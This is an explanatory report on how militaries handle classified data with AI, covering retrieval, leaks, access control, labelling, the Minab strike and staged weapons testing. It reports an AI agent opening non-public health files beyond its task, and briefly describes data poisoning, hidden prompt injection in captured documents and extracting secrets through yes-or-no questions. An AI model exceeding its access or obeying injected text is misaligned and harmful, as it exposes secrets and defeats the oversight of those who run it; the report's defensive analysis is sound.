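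A trained model is safer if only people allowed to see all its training data can use it, but this restriction soon becomes impractical for a model with wide knowledge. Besides a general security clearance (official permission to see information up to a given classification level), people need separate permission for particular programmes. Ten restricted programmes allow 1,024 combinations of access, and no armed force would train a model for each.

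Errors are also easier to fix with retrieval. If an analyst corrects a file, the next search finds the corrected version, but a model trained on the old file may keep repeating the error until developers retrain it.

However, retrieval can't teach a model a skill, such as recognising radar echoes. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, argues that a general-purpose language model "doesn't know our secrets, doesn't speak our language" and has no concept of operational security. The article proposes training the model on unclassified military material first, then on secret data inside a system with no internet connection.

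### The Pentagon's plan to train models on secret data

In March 2026, citing a US defence official, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a similar plan. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models on material that could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. At the time, the companies' models could read classified data but not learn from it.

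The training would take place in data centres accredited for secret work, where the Pentagon would combine a copy of a model with the data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using any secret data, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

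These rules would limit what company staff could see during training, but they don't settle who could query the finished model. That is the harder problem when access to what the model has learned can't be restricted by user. Owning the data also doesn't by itself give the Pentagon control of a model that contains traces of it. Testers could use the unclassified trials to measure leaks by planting made-up facts in the training material and counting how many the model later revealed to users who shouldn't have access to them.

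More companies' models have since reached secret networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* later put the number at eight. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, a senior official says that about 90% of the secret work that had used models from the AI company Anthropic had moved to other suppliers by September. A model on a secret network can read secret data, but that doesn't mean anyone has trained it on that data.

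### Leaks, and harmless facts that add up to a secret

A trained model can leak its training data by repeating it in its output. Researchers have already got commercial chatbots to reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

The weak point in retrieval is the classification level marked on each file. If somebody marks a Secret file as unclassified, the search program will show it to anyone. Such mistakes are probably common. In August 2026 the US Air Force blamed outdated software for high error rates among the hundreds of officials who decide what is secret, according to ExecutiveGov. It also said they often classify too much, which prevents leaks but keeps useful files from people who need them.

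Staff can also leak data by using the wrong tool. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. A difference that large would tempt some people to put government files into Claude, though the official didn't describe doing so. Since September, Pentagon rules have barred software teams from entering non-public information into AI tools outside the department's own systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that suppliers of approved tools must guarantee that they won't train outside models on government data.

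Aggregation is harder to prevent because each document may be harmless by itself. Suppose a delivery record shows that a base received 24 interceptors, and a waste-collection record shows that it has since sent away 15 empty launch canisters. Neither record gives the number of interceptors left, but together they show that about nine remain. A program that checks permissions one file at a time would let a clerk see both records, and a language model could do the subtraction without the clerk realising that the answer was secret.

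The Pentagon's data office now connects about 800 data sources and reaches roughly 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Eight hundred sources make 319,600 possible pairs, far too many for people to review. Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy head, said that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, was designed to help users find insights in archives they previously couldn't search effectively. Connecting the data helps users find those insights, but it also leads to aggregation.

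### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

An enemy who can't read a secret archive may still be able to corrupt what goes into it. Data poisoning can target the examples a model learns from or the documents it later consults, and the damage may not show up in ordinary testing. Suppose a recognition model correctly identifies 98% of 10,000 test images. If poisoning makes it miss one type of drone that appears in only 20 of them, its score falls to about 97.8%, even though it would miss every drone in a raid made up of that type.

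Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has worried that a rogue developer at a supplier could "poison the model", train it to make things up on purpose, or teach it to ignore instructions (Fortune, 2026). He did not claim that this had happened, and he was in a contract dispute with Anthropic at the time. The possibility is still real, because the Pentagon buys models whose training it did not control.

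Prompt injection affects models that read text. A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text and can't reliably tell instructions from evidence. Text hidden in a captured document could make the model leave a warning out of its summary or describe a hostile unit as harmless. Intelligence staff can't avoid the risk by excluding untrusted sources, because much of their work is reading what the enemy wrote. Software that processes only radar measurements reads no text, so the danger is greater in briefings before an attack than in tracking a missile.

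### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file browser or an email program. It may open, change or send things its user never intended it to. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Agents on a military network could do the same whenever their permissions cover more files than their task requires. Their speed adds to the damage, because an agent that opens ten files a second can go through 36,000 in an hour.

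*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". The Pentagon has announced plans for a network of agents to support battle management and targeting. According to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. That promise covers the decision to attack, but an agent could open the wrong files or pass on a secret long before anyone made that decision.

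### Stale data and the school in Minab

Data can also be wrong without an attacker tampering with it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The target was fixed, so planners had far more time than an air defence crew would have.

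The US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because the site was once part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to Just Security. Satellite images show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

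Within two weeks of the strike, Reuters (2026) and The New York Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, had traced the error to outdated target data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

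In July CNN reported that Pentagon databases had flagged some of the Iranian target records as outdated, but that senior commanders approved strikes without rechecking them. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders skipped the recheck for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

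AI seems to have played a part, though it did not create the false label. Planners used Maven, a system made by the US company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff prepare and coordinate attacks. They entered the site with its old military label, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that work on target lists, which used to take hours, had taken minutes. They also said some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why.

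Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a program can work as designed and still pass on a wrong record. Staff may also have relied on the program for a check it did not make. CNN's account fits this if the warnings stayed in the databases and Maven did not display them, or if commanders saw them and went ahead anyway. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

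There were other causes too. The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time for review. The Pentagon had also cut nine of the ten people on the US Central Command team that works to prevent civilian deaths, and nobody from that team reviewed the school site. The investigators' full report could show how much each cause mattered, but in October Pentagon officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

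### Could automated checks have caught the error?

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that more automation could help catch such errors. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says it has caught some anomalies.

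The argument is strong for planned strikes. Suppose 20 records on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong. A check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send 67 targets for review. If each review took half an hour, eight analysts could finish in just over four hours. In Minab, public satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, which a model could plausibly have flagged.

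A flag only helps if somebody acts on it, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings and bypassed them. A warning that a record is old is easy to dismiss when hundreds of records are old, but a picture of a playground is much harder to ignore. Public maps can also be wrong, and an enemy could add false schools to them to protect real bases. A match with a public map should therefore prompt a closer look, and the lack of a match shouldn't clear a target for attack.

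### The cost of holding data back

Minab is also a reason to share more data. The analyst's 2019 note could have saved the school if it had reached the database that planners used. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated secrecy procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes" and ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify and declassify information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that Feinberg presented AI as a way out of this "dysfunction". But if the tools learn from past decisions, they may also learn the errors that the Air Force complained about.

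According to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the problem a Catch-22, because too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks with 10 hostile ones, half of the model's alarms were correct. If secrecy kept its developers from getting the radar signatures of allied jets, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 3% as a result, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Some of the extra false alarms would be allied jets mistaken for threats.

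Missing data links have also killed people, and contributed to both Patriot shootdowns of friendly jets in 2003. Port Shuaiba is weaker evidence for sharing data because, if the soldiers there are right, they had the warning but lacked counter-drone equipment. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that soldiers said they had seen prewar intelligence listing the site as an Iranian target, and that others said the Army had turned down requests for the equipment. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect them.

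The best compromise depends on the type of data. Interceptor counts and aircraft positions change by the minute, so a model trained on them would be out of date before anyone used it. Looking them up when needed is safer and more accurate. Intelligence reports also suit retrieval, because analysts correct them and only some people are allowed to read them. Radar signatures change slowly, and a recognition model has to be trained on them. Secrets are harder to extract from such a model than from a chatbot because it returns only a label and a score, but an enemy who stole it could test disguises against it indefinitely.

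## How access to military data is controlled

Retrieval protects a secret only if the search program can identify the user and determine who may read each file. Armed forces combine several layers of protection, from outer layers that separate whole networks to inner ones that check individual files and users.

### Separate networks

The US armed forces run separate networks for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. An attacker on the internet has no direct route to a file on the Secret network, and a clerk can't email that file to an outside address by mistake. But separation doesn't restrict people already on the network. Thousands of them may hold a Secret clearance, while only a few need to know where the launchers around one port are. Someone can also remember a secret and type it into a computer on another network.

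The Pentagon divides its AI tools in the same way. GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud rating for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff can use GenAI.mil to draft a supply plan, but not to list the batteries around a port if their positions are Secret.

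Models for secret work, including those in Palantir's Maven, run in separate deployments. Vincent reports that suppliers, installation methods and security levels differ between them, so approval for one doesn't carry over to another. One official told her that GenAI.mil wouldn't let them build agents or use the platform inside their inbox. These restrictions make the platform less useful but limit the damage a mistaken model could do. Other users may have more freedom, since in July GenAI.mil staff were teaching sailors to build agents.

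### What staff may enter into AI tools

Separate networks can't stop someone from typing a secret into the wrong tool, so the Pentagon also relies on written rules. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) contains the September ban on putting non-public information into outside AI tools. The ban covers code, configuration scripts, schematics and documentation. Even tools on the department's own systems need approval. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, links the ban to officials' concern about leaks through commercial tools.

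Approved tools must also let officials audit how people use them. An audit can show what staff typed, but officials would need the supplier's own records to check its promise not to train outside models on that text. The ban appears in a chapter on writing software, so it gives less direct guidance to an analyst who wants a summary of intelligence reports.

### Guards between networks

Military networks have to exchange some data with other networks. An air defence battery on a Secret network needs civilian flight data from an unclassified one, and allies need each other's radar tracks. A cross-domain guard inspects and filters the data that passes between networks. It can scan incoming files for malicious code. Before releasing a file, it can check the label, search for forbidden terms and strip out hidden data such as the editing history.

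Guards work best on messages with a fixed format. If a track message consists of ten numbers, the guard can check that each is within an allowed range, round the position to hide the radar's precision, and pass the message on in milliseconds. Ordinary prose is much harder to check. "The port is well covered until Thursday" contains no coordinates or forbidden terms, but an enemy could learn from it when to attack. A guard may also let through a report that contains a prompt injection, because the hidden instruction looks like any other sentence.

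### Labels bound to files

A guard doesn't have to interpret a file's contents if the file has a security label. NATO calls for a label on every data asset. Its STANAG 4774 standard sets out how to write the label, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to attach it to the data.

The label identifies the security policy it follows (NATO's or a country's), the classification level and any further categories. A restrictive category admits only people who hold every permission it lists, such as membership of a secret programme. A permissive category admits anyone who matches at least one entry, such as a country on a list. A user may read the file if all three of these conditions hold:

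user's clearance ≥ file's classification level

user holds every restrictive permission listed

user matches at least one permissive entry, if there are any

Isode (2026), a company that sells secure messaging software, notes that the access check always compares a label with a clearance, and that software generally can't compare two labels. Isode also explains that a separate policy file contains the matching rules and translates other countries' labels into local ones. A mistake in this file can expose every document with a given kind of label, rather than just the one document a mislabeling would expose.

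Binding stops people from separating or swapping labels. In a strong binding, software computes a digital fingerprint of the file, combines it with the label and signs the result with a secret key. If anybody edits the file or changes the label, the signature no longer matches. INFODAS, which sells labelling software, advertises that even the smallest change to a file invalidates its label and blocks its release from a classified network. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers mechanisms of "various types and strengths", so some bindings are weaker. A valid signature proves only who applied the label and that nobody has changed it since, so the label may still have been wrong from the start.

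Retrieval complicates labelling because search programs usually cut documents into passages. *json ism*, a US example of machine-readable labels, shows how to label both a whole document and its individual parts. If each passage keeps its own label, a user with no clearance can still read the unclassified paragraphs of a Secret report. Giving every passage the whole document's label is safer but hides those paragraphs. If the program loses the labels when it builds its search index, later checks cannot use them to control access.

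### Rules about who may read what

Attribute-based access control grants or refuses each request by applying written rules to facts about the user, the data and the situation. The facts about the data come from its label. A rule might allow officers assigned to a port's defence to read its air defence plan, but only from a coalition terminal and only until the operation ends. This would stop a colleague who has the same clearance but isn't assigned to the port, or a thief using a stolen password on an unknown laptop, but it wouldn't prevent an authorised officer from leaking the plan.

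User records also have to be up to date. Suppose a network has 5,000 users, 2% change jobs each month, and administrators take two weeks to update each record. At any moment, about 50 people still have the permissions from their previous job.

The US Army was still working towards this kind of control in October 2025. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, asked, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" He also asked how to get the data tagged and labelled.

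### Logs and audits

A log records who asked for what and what they received. It helps investigators trace a leak and may deter users who know it exists, but it doesn't block leaks. Somebody has to check the log for it to be useful. If 100,000 people each ask ten questions a day, the log grows by a million entries daily, and auditors who read 1,000 at random will miss almost all of them. Software can search for unusual patterns, such as a supply clerk asking about radar positions, but a patient spy who asks one ordinary question a day may go unnoticed.

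The log also needs protection. A sudden burst of questions about one port could reveal a planned operation.

### One request, step by step

Suppose country A has air defence batteries at a port, and an officer from its ally, country B, works in the coalition cell that helps defend it. The officer has a Secret clearance. On the coalition's Secret network, the officer asks an AI assistant which batteries cover the port. The search program finds four relevant documents, verifies their signatures, and compares each label with the officer's permissions:

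| Document | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defence plan: Batteries 1 and 2 cover the port | Secret; countries A, B and C | Supply |
| Duty roster: Battery 2 covers only the northern approach | Restricted; countries A and B | Supply |
| Repair report: Battery 2's radar is broken until Thursday | Secret; country A only | Withhold (nationality) |
| Interceptor stocks | Secret; countries A and B; stock programme only | Withhold (no programme permission) |

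A Top Secret study of weaknesses in the batteries' radars is on a different network, so the search program can't find it at all.

The model receives the question, the relevant passages from the plan and the roster, and an instruction to answer only from those passages. It doesn't receive the other two documents or their titles. Its answer is that Batteries 1 and 2 cover the port, but Battery 2 covers only the northern approach.

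Before the officer sees this answer, separate software checks that the passages mention both batteries, which would catch an invented one. It then labels the answer Secret, the highest classification level among the sources, and releasable to countries A and B, the countries that may read all of the sources. If the officer tries to send the answer to country C, a guard will block it, even though country C may read the defence plan.

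Finally, the system writes a log entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and time | Officer B-117, coalition terminal, 14:02 |
| Question | Which batteries cover the port? |
| Supplied | Defence plan, duty roster |
| Withheld | Repair report (nationality), interceptor stocks (programme) |
| Model | Name and version |
| Answer | Full text; Secret, countries A and B |

Every check worked, but the answer could still get people killed, because the officer thinks two batteries are protecting the port when only one has a working radar, and might send a ship there. The assistant could warn that its answers may be incomplete and name someone in country A who can release more. It would have to attach this warning to every answer, because a warning that appeared only when the program had withheld something would reveal that it had done so.

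### Why the filter comes before the model

A designer could instead give the model all four documents and instruct it not to reveal the last two. Wharton's Mack Institute cautions that defence and intelligence agencies need to work out when limits trained into a model are not enough to protect sensitive information.

A model can reveal a document's contents without quoting it. If an officer asked whether to request another battery, a model with access to a report that the current one needs repair would probably answer yes. A final check for secret material in the answer wouldn't catch this, because the word "yes" isn't secret. Eight truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number out of 256, so a patient user could work out a battery's exact interceptor count unless the stock list was withheld from the model.

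The program should also remove documents the user is not allowed to read before it ranks the rest. If it picks the five best matches first and then removes three restricted ones, the model is left with two documents, although the archive may contain others that the user could read and that would improve the answer. A user who normally gets five sources could also infer that three are missing.

The broken radar shows the drawback of filtering first. Country A could reduce this problem by giving one of its own officers an assistant with access to all four documents and letting that officer decide what to tell allies. This might take several minutes, which is fine for planning but too slow during an attack. For emergencies, country A could agree in advance to share a few facts automatically, such as whether each battery is working.

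### An agent's permissions

The system should check an AI agent's permissions every time the agent opens a file or uses a tool. Suppose an archive contains 2 million files, the officer using the agent may read 10,000 of them, and the task requires 40. If the agent misunderstood the task or followed a hidden instruction, it could expose all 2 million files when running under an administrator's account, 10,000 with the officer's permissions, and only 40 with permissions for this task alone. An agent that only answers questions also doesn't need permission to send, change or delete files.

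Under the principle of least privilege, an AI agent can open only the files its task requires. A Department of War instruction includes this principle among its requirements for secure software. The drawback is that the agent has to stop and ask if it needs another file. If that happens often, a busy officer may start approving every request without reading it.

### The gaps in the US Army's NGC2 prototype

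An early version of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, lacked several of these protections. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The company said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks after winning it.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, warned in an internal memo that any authorised user of the Army's NGC2 prototype, a battlefield communication system, could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). The prototype also ran outside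 companies' applications the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. In excerpts published in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army and the supplier identify vulnerabilities quickly and mitigate them (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

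These replies and the memo can both be true, since prototypes have faults and reviewers are supposed to find them before soldiers depend on the system. But Palantir was defending its own product, while Chiulli's main complaint was about who could access data across the whole system. None of the three replies explained how access worked after the fixes.

By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications, and security teams were continuously scanning new software, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During a recent test, monitoring tools automatically quarantined an application after detecting unusual behaviour in it. This suggests the Army can now see much more of what happens on the system. However, the account comes from Army officials and doesn't establish that NGC2 now restricts data by clearance and need.

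Soldiers also need to use the system under fire. An earlier version made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the suppliers to replace this with a single login and further security checks in the background. The change makes sense, but an enemy who captures a tablet that is still logged in may see everything its owner could, which makes it even more important to limit what each user can see.

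In October 2026 the Army awarded Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend NGC2 to more units, starting with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Any remaining gap in access controls would affect far more people than it did in the prototype. The September 2026 software instruction might not catch such gaps early, because it exempts software funded from research and prototype budgets until it enters acquisition or operational use.

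### Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom

Developers of recognition models need many examples at once, so checking one request at a time doesn't suit them. Ukraine instead lets companies work with the data inside a secure environment, the Brave1 Dataroom, which it opened in January 2026. There they can train and test models for detecting and intercepting drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* that it contains ordinary and thermal images, collected by service members in the war, of aerial targets including Shahed-type attack drones.

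Developers must pass security checks to use the Brave1 Dataroom, according to Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models*. Military Times' *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) reports that only Ukrainian companies have access because the training data is sensitive. The ministry describes these companies training their own models on a platform built with Palantir's software, although the Military Times title suggests that the data goes to Palantir's AI. By June 2026 more than 100 companies had access, the ministry reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

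Keeping the data in one place is safer than sending copies to 100 companies, and it makes their work easier to monitor. But a company eventually has to take its trained model out and install it in a drone, which Russia could capture and study. Each additional company also adds some risk. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something in a year, there would be a 39% chance of at least one leak among 100 companies.

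The risk is probably worth taking for this data. Russia already knows what its own drones look like, although the images could help it learn which views and weather conditions Ukraine's models handle badly. The risk would be harder to justify for the radar signatures of Ukraine's own aircraft.

### Wrong labels and the plan to automate them

The guard, the search program and the final check on the answer aren't independent, because they all read the same labels. One Secret file marked as unclassified may therefore get past all three. If the checks were independent and each missed one leak in 100, only one leak in a million would get past all of them.

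The Pentagon wants AI to help with labelling. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. The Pentagon plans to begin a small deployment within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, Lawrence reports. These decisions first establish what information is secret, and until now only specially designated officials have made them.

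The volume of material is a strong argument for automation. The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reviewing them would keep roughly 2,600 people busy for a year. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce labelling errors and help information reach allies faster. He added that much of the information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter greatly.

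Wallin also warned that AI could mislabel information faster than people do. Allies with weaker security might then receive secrets sooner, and an enemy could piece together a secret from several documents the system had declassified. He questioned the trial's short length. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use.

Software that labelled 99% of the backlog correctly would still get 1.4 million pages wrong. Officials might do worse, but the Air Force has described their error rates only as "high". The trial should therefore test ACME and experienced officials on the same documents, and count secrets marked too low separately from harmless files marked too high. It would also have to be large, because even if ACME marked no secrets too low in 3,000 randomly chosen pages, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or 140,000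 pages across the backlog.

A mistake in the central reference would do more damage than a mistake on one page. If ACME wrongly listed an interceptor's range as unclassified, staff who followed the reference would mislabel every new document that mentioned the range. Officials could let ACME label routine documents by itself but still approve each change to the reference. Reviewing those changes would take far less time than reading 140 million pages.

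## How staged testing limits targeting errors

A model permitted to read every file it needs can still mistake a helicopter for a drone. Testers try to find such errors before anyone gets hurt, in stages that start with old recordings and end with real attacks. The early stages are inexpensive and can cover thousands of cases, while later stages are more realistic but slower and more dangerous.

Suppose an army wants to protect an airbase with a model that uses radar and camera data to label each track "attack drone", "harmless" or "unknown". If the tests go well, a gun will eventually fire at attack drones without waiting for approval. Helicopters and light aircraft also fly in the area, so the army wants the model to label no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless objects as attack drones, the rate that made about 99% of alarms correct in the earlier example.

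### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in a share p of cases. The chance that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model makes no mistakes in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. To support the army's target of 1 in 10,000, the model needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the army would then need about 47,000 trials.

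The trials must be independent. A camera taking 30 pictures a second collects 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but pictures of the same drone in the same light are mostly repeats. If the pictures came from 30 flights, the true upper bound on the error rate could be nearer 10% than 1 in 10,000.

### The stages and their pass marks

The army should set the pass marks before the first test, because a team that has spent two years on a system will be tempted to lower them. The figures below are hypothetical examples for the imagined airbase.

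| Stage | What happens | Result that opens the next stage | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back recordings | Model labels recordings it did not train on | Catches 95% of drones; calls no crewed aircraft a drone in 1,500 passes | Fix the data and retrain |
| Simulation | Software faces invented raids | No shot at a crewed aircraft in 30,000 varied raids | Fix the software or retrain |
| Hardware in the loop | Real computers and controls receive simulated signals | Labels arrive within a second; no unintended firing command | Fix the hardware or its settings |
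| Shadow mode | Model labels the real sky, but nobody acts on its output | No false alarm in 30,000 harmless tracks | Add the failures to the data and retrain |
| Live fire | Soldiers shoot at target drones | At least 18 of 20 hit; no safety rule broken | Fix the fault and correct the simulation |
| Limited fielding | Gun may fire automatically only in one zone | No wrong shot, and enough real attacks to judge by | Require approval for every shot again |
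| Monitoring | Staff watch for changes for as long as the system is in use | System stays in use | Go back to the previous version |

### Recordings held back from training

The army has recordings of 20,000 passes by drones, birds and aircraft. Before training starts, testers set aside 4,000 for testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises US government test teams, gives 10% to 30% as the typical share. Testers should set aside whole flights, and preferably everything from one or two sites. Otherwise they may test the model on an image taken a tenth of a second after one it trained on.

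Held-back recordings are good for finding common mistakes and weak spots, as long as testers don't rely on overall accuracy. The guidebook gives the example of a terrorism model that would be 99.99999% accurate if it always predicted no attack, but would miss every attack. Testers therefore count missed drones and false alarms separately, for each type of object and kind of weather. If the airbase model catches 97% of drones overall but only 80% at dusk, the developers add more dusk recordings and retrain it.

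The recordings can't show how the model would handle an object nobody has recorded. They also can't reveal a labelling mistake repeated throughout the archive. If an analyst labelled every glider as a drone, the model would score well by repeating the error.

An inadequate model can also pass by luck if developers submit enough versions. If each of 20 equally inadequate versions has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If tests reuse the same recordings, developers can gradually fit the model to them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI, therefore requires an independent test set that developers never see. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include unfamiliar cases.

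### Simulation, and how engineers check it

Most recordings show one or two objects. A simulation can put 60 drones, a flock of birds and a medical helicopter in the same sky, then repeat the raid thousands of times with different weather and radar failures. This exposes errors that come from interactions between parts of the system. In a simulated raid on an airbase, for example, a drone crosses behind the helicopter, the tracking software swaps their labels, and the gun aims at the helicopter. Engineers then fix the tracking software and run every raid again.

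Thirty thousand simulated raids without an error support an error rate below 1 in 10,000 within the simulation. Whether that rate holds in real raids depends on how closely the simulation matches them. In the fighter-pilot study described earlier, the simulated airliners flew at less than half the cruising speed of real ones, and running more simulations would not have revealed the problem.

Engineers first verify that a simulation does what its designers intended, then validate it by comparing its results with reality. An official then accredits it for a stated purpose, so a simulation accepted for slow drones over land can't automatically support a claim about missiles over the sea.

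To validate the simulation, the airbase engineers use it to predict how far away the model will recognise a certain drone, and they record the prediction before any flight. They predict 4 kilometres, with a typical spread of 0.3 kilometres between flights. Ten real flights average 3.4 kilometres. An average of ten flights would rarely differ from the prediction by more than 0.2 kilometres by chance, so the simulation is probably wrong. The engineers discover they left out the heat haze above the runway. After adding it, they need new flights to check the correction, because they adjusted the simulation to match the first ten.

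Even then, a simulation that matches live tests at a few points won't necessarily be accurate between them. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that learned models can react to features of the data that people would consider irrelevant, and a simulation may lack those features. It adds that the usual methods can't validate a simulation where there is no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. One of the studies it quotes recommends simulating thousands of cases and then running real tests of the extreme ones. This is a sensible way to use a few flights, though it can only check extremes that somebody thought to simulate.

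Missile defence depends even more on simulation. Live tests are few because each one uses up an interceptor and a target. Even 20 successes in 20 tests would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Anyone claiming a much lower rate is relying on a simulation, which may not yet include the newest threats.

### Real hardware and the real sky

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the computers, controls and radio links that soldiers will use, and feed them simulated signals. Until this test, the model may have run on a large computer. Suppose it labelled 100 tracks a second there, but labels only 20 a second on the computer at the airbase. With 100 tracks in the sky, each label can be up to five seconds old, and in five seconds a drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 250 metres. Engineers may compress the model to speed it up, but compression can change its answers,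 so they have to test it on the held-back recordings again.

These tests can also catch dangerous combinations of settings, such as the one behind the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003. A system with four software modes, three launcher states and a radio link that is up or down has only 24 combinations, so testers can try them all. But the testers still don't know whether real drones produce the signals they fed into the system.

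In shadow mode, the model receives live data from the base's sensors and the system records its output, but nobody acts on it. The crew shouldn't see the labels either, since these could influence what they do. In the first month, the model labels nine of 6,000 harmless tracks as attack drones, 15 times the rate the army will accept. Seven of the nine turn out to be storks gliding over the runway. The developers add the storks to the training data, retrain the model, and test it on the recordings again. When the new version returns to shadow mode, its count starts from zero.

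Reviewers have to find out what each object the model labelled really was, using flight plans, transponder records or a second camera. If they check only the alarms, they will find the false ones but miss the drones that the model labelled harmless. If real attacks are rare, the army can test the model by flying its own drones past the base without warning the crew.

At 200 harmless tracks a day, the base needs 150 days to collect 30,000. But perhaps only five a day are crewed aircraft, which would give 750 in that time. That could support a claim that the rate of the most serious error, mistaking a crewed aircraft for a threat, is below 0.4%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take more than 16 years. Running the same version at 30 similar bases would cut this to about 200 days, but any change to the model would restart the count at all of them.

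### Live fire

A live-fire test covers everything from detection to the falling debris. It is also an operational test when ordinary soldiers run the system in realistic conditions and people independent of the developer judge the results. Testers can then discover that smoke from the first burst blinds the camera, or that the crew can't find the stop button. Because testers can't fire at a helicopter with people on board, they disarm the gun and fly helicopters past it while the crew follows its normal procedure.

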